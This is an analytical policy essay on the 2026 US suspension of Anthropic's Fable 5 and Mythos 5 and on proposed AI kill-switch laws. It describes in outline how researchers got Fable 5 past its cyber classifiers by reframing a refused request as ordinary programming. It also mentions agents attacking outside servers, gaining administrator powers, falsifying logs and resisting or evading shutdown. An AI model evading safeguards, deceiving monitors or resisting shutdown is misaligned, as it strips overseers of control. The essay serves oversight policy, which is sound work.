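Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that block risky cybersecurity requests. Anyone who fully bypassed those classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5.

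By Thursday, Amazon researchers had found a way past them for at least some requests. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called officials that night to share its findings, and that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Accounts of what Amazon told officials conflict. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised only broader concerns about advanced models. A White House official told Wired that Jassy had called the Treasury secretary about Fable 5 itself.

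The main events of Friday 12 June, in US Eastern time, were as follows.

- Early in the day: Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and fail.
- 1 p.m.: The government tells Anthropic that it has 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat".
- 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives the export-control directive.
- About 10 p.m.: Users lose access to Fable 5.

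The time of the directive comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The other entries come from Axios, which relied on an unnamed official for the first and an unnamed source at Anthropic for the second. *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, also reports the 90 minutes, citing two unnamed people. Digital Today, relaying a Politico story, mentions 24 hours instead. If Axios has the times right, the 90 minutes were a deadline for a voluntary withdrawal and ran out almost three hours before the directive arrived. The directive itself took effect immediately.

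### The letter and its missing reasons

Perez describes the directive as unpublished and its legal basis as unstated. The government did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained the letter and printed it on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

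Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation. Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, though his order covered foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

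The Harvard Law Review essay doubts that either provision covers a person who types a question and reads the answer. The rules can treat releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but a user of Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code. The department had also earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a rival model. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases within the country exclude compiled programs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. A lawsuit filed on 23 June also challenged the department's reading.

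The public therefore has the text of the order and its claimed legal basis, but not the government's evidence or reasoning. Nolan (2026) lists reported fears of unauthorised Chinese access alongside Amazon's warning. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports official concern that some users of Mythos 5 had close links to China. If so, that could explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which did not depend on the safeguards that Amazon had got past. But thezvi cites reporting by The Verge that the concern about China arose from a brief incident weeks earlier, which had become confused with this one.

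### From foreign users to all users

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in. According to R Street, a Washington think tank, users do not have to state their nationality when they register and can easily disguise their location. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a foreign engineer in San Francisco, and blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed them.

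Users' nationality was even harder to check on business accounts. If the homeware chain's kettle agent had used Fable 5, Anthropic would have seen one American company's account but not the nationality of the buyer reading the results. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company might break the rules if its software automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model. With the order already in force and criminal penalties possible, the only safe way for Anthropic to comply was to suspend access for everyone.

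A nationality check prepared in advance could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans, but Anthropic would have had to collect proof of citizenship from a very large number of people. That would have posed greater privacy risks than the agent IDs discussed earlier.

The lack of such a check may not fully explain the total stop. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick that the order meant the model could not remain available. Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with the 1 p.m. demand to take down both models. If it is accurate, officials chose the rule knowing that Anthropic could not apply it selectively. If Anthropic had been able to separate Americans from foreigners, officials might have looked for another rule.

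### How serious was the bypass?

Officials had a case for acting before any damage was proven. They knew that researchers had got past the safeguards within days of release, and that the model behind those safeguards had dangerous hacking abilities. They could not establish in an afternoon how much more the same method might unlock. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a fast, sweeping stop as the cautious choice, leaving the technical argument for later. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Even thezvi, who thinks the government badly misread the evidence, argues that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable 5 when asked and disputed the matter afterwards.

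Anthropic replied on 12 June that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. It also discloses that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of them, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its first statement. Every other model that Anthropic tested could also write such code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In terms of the earlier calculation, the probability that the bypass was real was close to 1, but the harm that a stop could avoid was close to zero if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

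Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and largely agreed with Anthropic. She says Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security flaws. The researchers then presented the task as ordinary programming and needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. They had planted some of the flaws themselves. Anthropic gave her the report, and the two sides had not chosen her jointly, but thezvi had seen nobody dispute her description.

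These findings show that Amazon's examples were mostly harmless, but they are weaker evidence about what the method could do with harder targets. thezvi suggests a better test, in which someone uses the method on Fable 5 to attack a real, unpatched vulnerability that Mythos 5 can exploit and weaker models cannot. If that person gets no further than people using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the method adds little danger. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but the comparisons it describes use the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

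### What customers lost

Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to Opus 4.8. Some may not have known they were using Fable 5, because companies can set their software to adopt the newest model automatically. National Law Review advised companies to check model names, routing rules and fallbacks in live and test systems. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure does not show how many relied on it after three days or how many products failed.

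Organisations using Mythos 5 for security had no equal substitute. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said that many had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences before attackers had comparable tools. The stop was meant to make hacking harder, but it also interrupted this defensive work.

The order also applied to US allies. Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the US government refused. Anthropic had worked with Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards before release, so the order shut out one of the bodies best placed to assess the alleged flaw. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access too. The security executive Alex Stamos said that companies were signing backup contracts with non-American suppliers and installing models they could run themselves. Stamos opposed the order and did not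 say how many companies were doing this, but a customer that had just lost a model overnight would have good reason to.

### Mythos 5 first, Fable 5 later

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access. Fable 5 remained under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of institutions at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

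The new rule divided users by organisation instead of nationality. Anthropic could do this because it had released Mythos 5 only to selected organisations. Lutnick could have exempted trusted organisations on 12 June, and security teams would have kept Mythos 5 while the two sides argued about Fable 5. Before drafting an order, an official who wants a narrow stop should ask the provider which groups of customers it can already tell apart.

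Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier to recognise the reported method. It blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, by Anthropic's own measure, but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought this of the old safeguards, the case for the original order is weaker, but here too the public has only Anthropic's account.

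The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Fable 5 had been available to the public for three days before the stop, which lasted nearly 19 days.

The new classifier was probably not the only reason the models returned, since it did nothing to make Mythos 5 safer and Mythos 5 came back first. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways past its safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. In his public statement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but he did not name a test it had passed. Another provider could not tell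 from this what it would have to do to get a model back.

Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion. It might score high on the last, since rewording a request is obvious to try. With this scale, the two sides could still have disagreed in June, but they could have said which of the four criteria they disagreed about.

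### OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. Gizmodo reports that Lutnick also called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised against even a limited launch until other agencies had approved it.

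OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). It objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps good tools from developers, cyber defenders and others. The government cleared the model for general release on 7 July, and OpenAI released it two days later (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

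Perez traces the government's influence over this release to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. A June 2026 executive order on advanced AI gave officials no power to demand the delay or to stop Fable 5. But OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic turned down a request. A person familiar with the Fable 5 case described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", in which companies would avoid crossing the White House.

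The 13-day delay to GPT-5.6 was much less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5 because the public had not yet built anything on the new model. Fable 5 could have had a similar preview. A source close to Anthropic says that the company told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials later complained that Anthropic had not honoured the executive order, but the testing process in that order did not yet exist. Amazon found its method after only about two days with the released model, so two weeks of limited access for Amazon and a few other firms might have revealed it before the public release.

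## Who may order a stop, and on what evidence

The US government stopped Fable 5 with an export rule. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents and found that no American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. Only seven of the forty contain binding requirements about stopping. Lawmakers in Washington and California have proposed more direct powers, but none had become law by the start of December 2026. The proposals differ on who should decide and how much proof that person needs.

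### Powers already in law

The European Union's AI Act divides the power to stop a system among several parties. A firm that supplies a high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, must build in a way for a person to halt it. A supplier with reason to think its system breaks the rules must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system, must suspend its own use if it has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk. National market surveillance authorities can order a firm to withdraw an AI system. The European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and can fine a provider that refuses.

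Other countries have broader but less detailed powers. Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets a government agency ask a firm for an emergency shutdown, and the firm must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Vietnam's AI law lets the authorities demand that a firm suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to stop producing unlawful content when they find it, and let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to correct a breach.

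| Who can act | Trigger | Target | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU deployer | Reason to think the system presents a risk | Its own use of a high-risk system | December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU national authority | A finding that the system presents a risk | An AI system on its national market | August 2026 |
| European Commission | A breach of the rules for general-purpose models, or serious concern about large-scale harm | The model | August 2026 |
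| Korean government agency | Urgent danger to life or health | A service that uses AI or similar technology | December 2020 |
| Vietnamese authority | A serious incident | The AI system | March 2026 |
| Chinese regulator | A serious breach, or refusal to correct one | A generative AI service offered to the public | August 2023 |

Perez criticises the EU Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and when operation may resume. This is fair for the stop button and the deployer's duty, but less so for withdrawals, where the Act names an authority. That authority works slowly, however, because it must first evaluate the system and can then give the firm up to 15 working days to comply. In those three weeks, an agent that takes one harmful action a minute could take about 30,000.

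The EU Act would also do little about the kettle agent. Buying stock is not a high-risk use, so neither the stop-button requirement nor the duty to suspend would apply. A national authority could act only if the agent endangered health, safety or fundamental rights, which ordering too many kettles would not do.

In the United States, officials have to adapt powers meant for other purposes. The Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models in 2021, but only after an investigation and a settlement. The executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models. According to Perez, the order's only firm power to intervene is a direction to prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which applies after the damage is done.

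### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Lieu's draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack, which may explain why it fits the attack badly. A summary of the introduced bill by the legislation tracker PRIA, also titled *AI Kill Switch Act*, gives the same thresholds and penalties as the draft.

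The Act applies to a company only if it operates a covered AI system or a product that contains one, offers that technology to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if its development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Act exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

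In the kettle case, the Act would probably cover the model provider but not the retailer, the wholesaler or the payments firm. The revenue test also leaves a gap for new companies. A start-up could spend $2 billion training a dangerous model, release it in January, and remain outside the Act until the following year. The Secretary of Homeland Security could close this gap when revising the definitions of covered firms and systems, which the Act would require within 90 days and then every year.

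Covered firms would have to be able to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, including throttling, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Anadolu Agency lists throttling among the capabilities that firms would have to maintain, but the draft requires the Secretary only to consider mandating it. A final rule could therefore require a shutdown switch without requiring the ability to throttle.

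An emergency order would work as follows.

1. The Secretary, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the firm to take action in proportion to the nature and urgency of the incident. This can include any of the four required capabilities.
3. The firm acts as soon as practicable. It preserves the model's weights and operating records, tells users where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
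4. CISA checks this through an audit, the system's records or an inspection, and the Secretary reports to Congress.

The firm can ask the Secretary to reconsider the order and challenge it in a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. The firm's staff would still carry out the stop, because the government would not have its own access to the firm's servers.

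Breaking the Act's general rules could cost a firm up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. A firm that earned the minimum $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for defying an order would be about 15 times its daily revenue. For a firm earning $50 billion a year, that fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and a large provider might find it cheaper to pay than to stop. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to compel the firm.

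### June and July under the Act

The draft covers four kinds of incident. In the first, an AI system or somebody else sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down. In the second, the system unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. In the third, it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. In the fourth, people lose control of it, meaning it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Examples of lost control include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

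All four must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anadolu Agency notes that the attack might not have triggered the Act. The draft defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which another company's server clearly is not. But it does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that its hacking test was still under way. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system acts on equipment outside the test.

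The Act would not have given the government a better way to stop Fable 5 either. Amazon's researchers had shown that they could get past its safeguards, but they did so in a test, nobody had died, and the model had not sabotaged a shutdown. Lieu cited the hacking abilities of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that the law had not kept up, yet his bill authorises emergency orders only in response to incidents. Officials worried about a newly released model would still have to persuade the provider to stop it or find another legal power to use.

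Without this limit, a dangerous ability would be enough, and the government could withdraw almost any leading model at any time, because most of them can help an attacker to some extent. The drawback is that officials may have to wait for the first incident, though a loss of control can count as one before it causes any damage.

### California, the emergency buttons and Britain

California nearly enacted a shutdown requirement two years earlier. Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", but would have given no state agency the power to order one. It would also have required outside audits and made developers more clearly liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size, regardless of how people used them.

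On 18 September 2026, after the summer's attacks, Newsom told two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he asked for ways to require a kill switch and outside evaluators, and to widen reporting of incidents in which developers lose control of their systems. The order did not itself require a kill switch.

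The resulting recommendations go further than SB 1047. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The order would take effect immediately, though the company could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and the state's emergency office would investigate after every order, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that developers would also have to prepare verified plans for shutting down their models.

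A separate California proposal would give this power to a new commission, which could issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *All Initiatives*. The commission would also certify companies' safety plans every year, so it would know the companies well. But by issuing an emergency order, it might be admitting that it had certified a bad plan.

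Congress has several other bills with similar names. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. On 16 September, the Senate had blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on controlling agents. In November, three House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

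Hale (2026) reported on 14 September that the British government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The headline, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US*, suggests the objection that a British switch would not stop an American model. That is a good reason not to rely on a national switch alone, but Britain could still order a deployer on its territory to disconnect a foreign model. This would protect the deployer's customers, though not the rest of the world.

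| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | No agency; it required a shutdown capability | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee, with no votes |
| AI Emergency Button Acts | Not settled; two separate bills | Neither enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal government | Published as an outline |
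| California's recommendations | State officials | Not binding; legislators return on 7 December |
| British kill switch | None | Rejected by the government |

By 19 October the AI Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors, ten Democrats and two Republicans. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, newly elected to lead the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it in January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but President Trump can veto what they pass. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) forecasts openings for bipartisan bills but describes their scope and timing as uncertain. California may move sooner, though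 Newsom is leaving office and his successor has promised only to work on the recommendations from January.

### How much proof?

According to UA.News, California's recommendations would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a governance blog, objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" is a measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to interpret the words under pressure. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise call it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

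A numerical threshold is clearer but may be useless in an emergency. The planted web page made the kettle agent send a fraudster $400 every two minutes. At that rate, one agent would lose $288,000 a day and take 347 days to reach the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million. A thousand deceived agents at different shops would reach it in a little over eight hours, but each shop would see only its own losses. The draft Act does not explain whether officials may add up losses across customers.

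Very fast losses cause the opposite problem. Knight Capital's faulty trading program lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. At a constant rate, losses would have passed $100 million in about ten minutes, and three senior officials are unlikely to consult and issue an order in the remaining 35. Perez argues that existing institutions are weak against both small harms that accumulate and catastrophes that unfold too quickly for an agency or court to gather evidence.

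Triggers based on a system's behaviour can work earlier. If an agent has entered another firm's server with a stolen password, officials need not estimate the damage before acting. But some of the Act's behavioural triggers are hard to apply. Proving that a system concealed an "intention" requires establishing what it intended, and the records of its reasoning may be false. The definition of lost control is also broad. It arguably covers an agent that follows a fraudster's planted instructions, because the agent is pursuing a goal its owner did not intend, even if the only loss is one $400 deposit. The requirement that a stop be proportionate should prevent officials from shutting down a whole model over this, but the firm would have to rely on their judgement.

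Congress could keep the general definition and have CISA publish specific signals for each kind of incident, such as a confirmed login to an outside system or an attempt to copy the model's weights. CISA could revise these signals every year as systems change. The draft provides for yearly revision of which firms and systems the Act covers, but not of what counts as an incident.

The required proof should also depend on the measure, as the earlier thresholds of 0.1% for a throttle and 18% for a shutdown suggest. "Compelling evidence" presumably means something well above either figure. That standard is defensible for a compulsory shutdown, because the firm can still act voluntarily on weaker evidence, but it is too demanding for an order to limit one customer's agent for an hour. The Kill Switch Act's section on graded measures refers to a "credible risk", but that standard governs what firms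 may have to prepare for. Even a mild emergency order requires a determination that an incident has already occurred.

### The 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of past incidents offers some evidence on whether better laws would lead to more stops. Two language models coded the incidents under a protocol he had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 cases he kept, 241 involved a stop, and only 32 of those stops were technical. In another 632 cases, a stop was possible but did not happen. Perez attributes 506 of these, or 80%, to a lack of legal authority.

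The 80% figure depends heavily on what counts as authority. Perez describes cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, in which somebody had some practical ability to intervene but nobody had clear authority. Yet a platform can usually delete a fraudulent video under its own terms of service, and a bank can stop using its own scoring program without permission. Such cases may lack willingness or an obligation to act, rather than authority. If half of the 506 cases were like this, the share that lacked authority would fall to 40%.

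The two models that coded the cases could agree and both be wrong. They applied the same protocol, so both could repeat a mistake in the definition. They could also share errors because models from different laboratories learn from much of the same text. A better check would be for several lawyers to code a sample of the cases without seeing the models' answers, with "had authority but did not use it" as a separate category.

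The small number of stops labelled technical is similarly hard to interpret, because almost every stop of a software system involves some technical act. When a company withdraws a chatbot after bad publicity, for example, the decision is commercial, but somebody still has to switch the program off. The label presumably reflects what caused the stop. If so, the result supports Perez's view that a switch is useless without someone who has the authority and the motive to use it.

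He also found that stops became more common as systems became more autonomous, though autonomy itself may have little to do with this. A crash involving a self-driving car is visible, has an identifiable operator and attracts a safety regulator, while a deepfake can spread for weeks before its victim learns of it. For agents, the missing element was usually technical, so a law that only created the power to issue orders would help least with them. The requirement that firms build and maintain a shutdown capability would matter more, as would extending it beyond the model provider.

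### Developer, host, agency or court

The developer can act within minutes and understands the model better than anyone outside the firm. Supporters of leaving the decision to the developer can also argue that a mistaken stop is easier to reverse when there is no official whose reputation depends on it. But the developer also has financial reasons to delay, which O'Brien and colleagues list. Perez found no leading developer whose safety framework provides for halting a model that is already running.

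Liability could bring the provider's interests closer to the public's. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for its agents' attacks, and a large award would give providers more reason to act on the next alarm. But lawsuits take years, and a small firm facing ruin may gamble that nothing will go wrong. A provider that sells its own shopping agent could also cut off a rival's product and call it a safety measure, so providers should have to give the customer their reasons and evidence soon after a stop.

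The deployer knows more about what an agent is supposed to do, and the retailer should be free to stop its own kettle agent. But many deployers cannot stop an agent, at least not quickly. In a survey by Kiteworks, which sells security software, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals reported that their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast, according to ITPro. The exact figure deserves some caution because of the company's commercial interest, but a legal right to stop an agent is little help to a firm that has never tested a way to do it.

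**The host.** A cloud company can freeze a server when the customer is asleep or refuses to act. This helps if an agent has deceived its owner, as in the earlier case of the licensed model on rented machines. But the host usually doesn't know what a program is for, and a server running an agent that steals passwords may look much like a server running one that checks them for weaknesses. Some cloud companies also invest in model providers or compete with them.

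Perez proposes that every party controlling a stopping site have a duty to keep it working, and that a public authority have emergency power over the infrastructure. The Kill Switch Act would let the government order a large model provider to act, but would give it no general power over data centres or network companies. If the provider had lost control of its own systems, or another firm was running a stolen copy, the Secretary could order the provider to act, but the provider would be unable to stop the system.

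**A government agency.** An agency does not lose sales when it orders a stop, and it can demand evidence from several firms. However, it may act too slowly and understand too little. Aviation is a mixed precedent. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second of two fatal crashes and after China and the European Union had already acted. It had the legal power throughout but waited for data linking the crashes, and an AI agent can do its damage in far less than three days.

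An agency could act faster if it decided some cases in advance. It could tell providers that a confirmed attack on an outside network requires an immediate pause, much as a stock market's circuit breaker sets the limit for halting trading before the market opens. Staff would then only have to check whether the attack had happened. The agency would also need its own technical experts and a right to inspect providers' records so that it could understand the evidence. Perez wants independent evaluators to have the same access, because an AI system can corrupt the evidence used to decide whether to stop it.

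Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories that hire them. California's recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies, which would remove some of this pressure. An assigned auditor might still be reluctant to conclude that a model they once approved has become unsafe.

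A court offers the best protection against a groundless order, because a judge has no stake in the product and hears both sides. But hearing both sides is slow, and judges have to rely on experts whom the parties choose. Under American workplace law, inspectors ask a court to halt work that poses an imminent danger. This is workable for a trench that may collapse tomorrow, but much less so for software that can send 60 fraudulent payments before a lawyer can file the request.

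Judges are more useful soon after an emergency order than before it. In May 2010, after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal court blocked the order in June, finding that officials had not shown why the failure of one rig justified stopping them all. The same objection could apply to an order that shuts down a model for all customers because one customer's agent has misbehaved. Both the Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations would let an order take effect while the firm challenges it. This puts preventing harm ahead of preventing mistaken orders, which is reasonable only if a judge can hear the case within days.

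**Several parties together.** Joint decisions can reduce both missed and needless stops. Suppose an agency, a provider and a host each recognise 80% of real emergencies and each mistake 10% of false alarms for emergencies. If their errors are independent, the results are as follows.

| Who must agree | Real emergencies stopped | False alarms stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One party, acting as sole judge | 80% | 10% |
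| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 89.6% | 2.8% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the provider, the host and the agency to agree leads to fewer false stops and fewer missed emergencies than letting one party decide alone. Requiring all three to agree almost eliminates false stops but misses nearly half of the real emergencies, because any one party can block a stop. Requiring agreement helps less if the parties make the same mistakes. For example, an agent that falsifies the provider's logs might mislead all three if the host and the agency rely on copies of those logs. The host should therefore check its own network records, and the agency should check the victim's, so that at least some of the evidence doesn't come from the provider.

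Waiting for a second party also delays a stop. The earlier rule for freezing a server could apply more widely. Any of the three parties could impose a narrow stop for an hour, but two would have to agree to extend it or apply it to more customers. In an emergency too large for a narrow stop, such as an attack on a power grid, the agency could order a full stop alone but would have to defend it in court. Each party could then act quickly within its own area, but none could shut down a model used by millions for long without persuading someone else.

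### Forged orders and hacked switches

Making an AI system easier to stop also makes it easier for the wrong person to stop it. The Indian Express (2026) reports concern that hackers could take over a kill switch, as people have feared with similar functions in phones. An attacker who wanted to disable a hospital's AI tools before stealing its data might find it easier to send a shutdown command than to break into each tool.

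The Kill Switch Act reduces this risk by leaving the controls with the firms. An intruder at Homeland Security could not switch off a model directly and would have to deceive the firm with a false order. A government-run switch would be faster, but a single break-in could then affect every provider connected to it. Each firm should still keep its shutdown controls separate from ordinary staff and agent accounts, because agents can gain administrator powers, as some did in July.

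The draft should cover false orders in more detail. It does not explain how a firm can check that an order comes from the Secretary, and a fine of up to $20 million a day gives staff a reason to obey a convincing fake. As with requests between firms, signed messages and a call to a number already on file would expose most forgeries. The law could also give firms up to, say, 15 minutes to verify an order without breaching it. At a rate of one a minute, that delay would allow up to 15 more harmful actions, which is worth accepting to avoid shutting down a hospital's software on a criminal's instructions.

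False evidence is harder to deal with, because the order based on it is genuine. A company could plant files that make a competitor's agent appear to have attacked someone, and an agent could do the same to another agent. The agency should therefore compare records from at least two firms that do not share a system before it orders a broad stop. It could impose a narrow limit in the meantime.

### Political misuse

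A government could use a stopping power to punish a company for its politics or to suppress answers that officials dislike. The Fable 5 order gave companies reason to worry about this, because it came without published evidence and after Anthropic had refused a request. Supporters of the Kill Switch Act answer that having no clear power is more dangerous. One supporter argues in a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down, and that Congress should act before a crisis forces it to.

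A dedicated law could protect companies better than the present situation, in which officials look for any existing rule they can use. The Kill Switch Act requires an incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and access to a court, none of which the export directive involved. But the Act would not repeal the export rules, so an official who could not show that an incident had occurred could still send another letter from the Commerce Department. Congress would have to decide whether the new procedure replaces the old powers in cases about AI models.

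Some of the draft's terms leave room for misuse. The Secretary decides whether an incident has occurred and also rules on the firm's request for reconsideration. The Secretary must consult the other two officials but does not need their agreement, and all three serve at the president's pleasure. Firms must also be able to suspend users whom the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or the product's terms of service. An emergency order requires an incident, but once one has occurred, an official might try to include unrelated accounts. Congress could prevent this by limiting each order to the systems and accounts involved in the incident and by forbidding orders based on the opinions a model expresses.

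Secrecy would make abuse harder to detect. Under the draft, freedom of information requests do not cover non-public information that firms submit, which makes sense for details of an unrepaired vulnerability. But the draft does not require the government to publish the order. Within a day or two, the government could publish a short notice naming the model, the kind of incident and the measure without helping an attacker. California has its own reason to be careful, because Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and a governor in that position might be tempted to make an example of an unpopular company or to spare one that had donated to his campaign.

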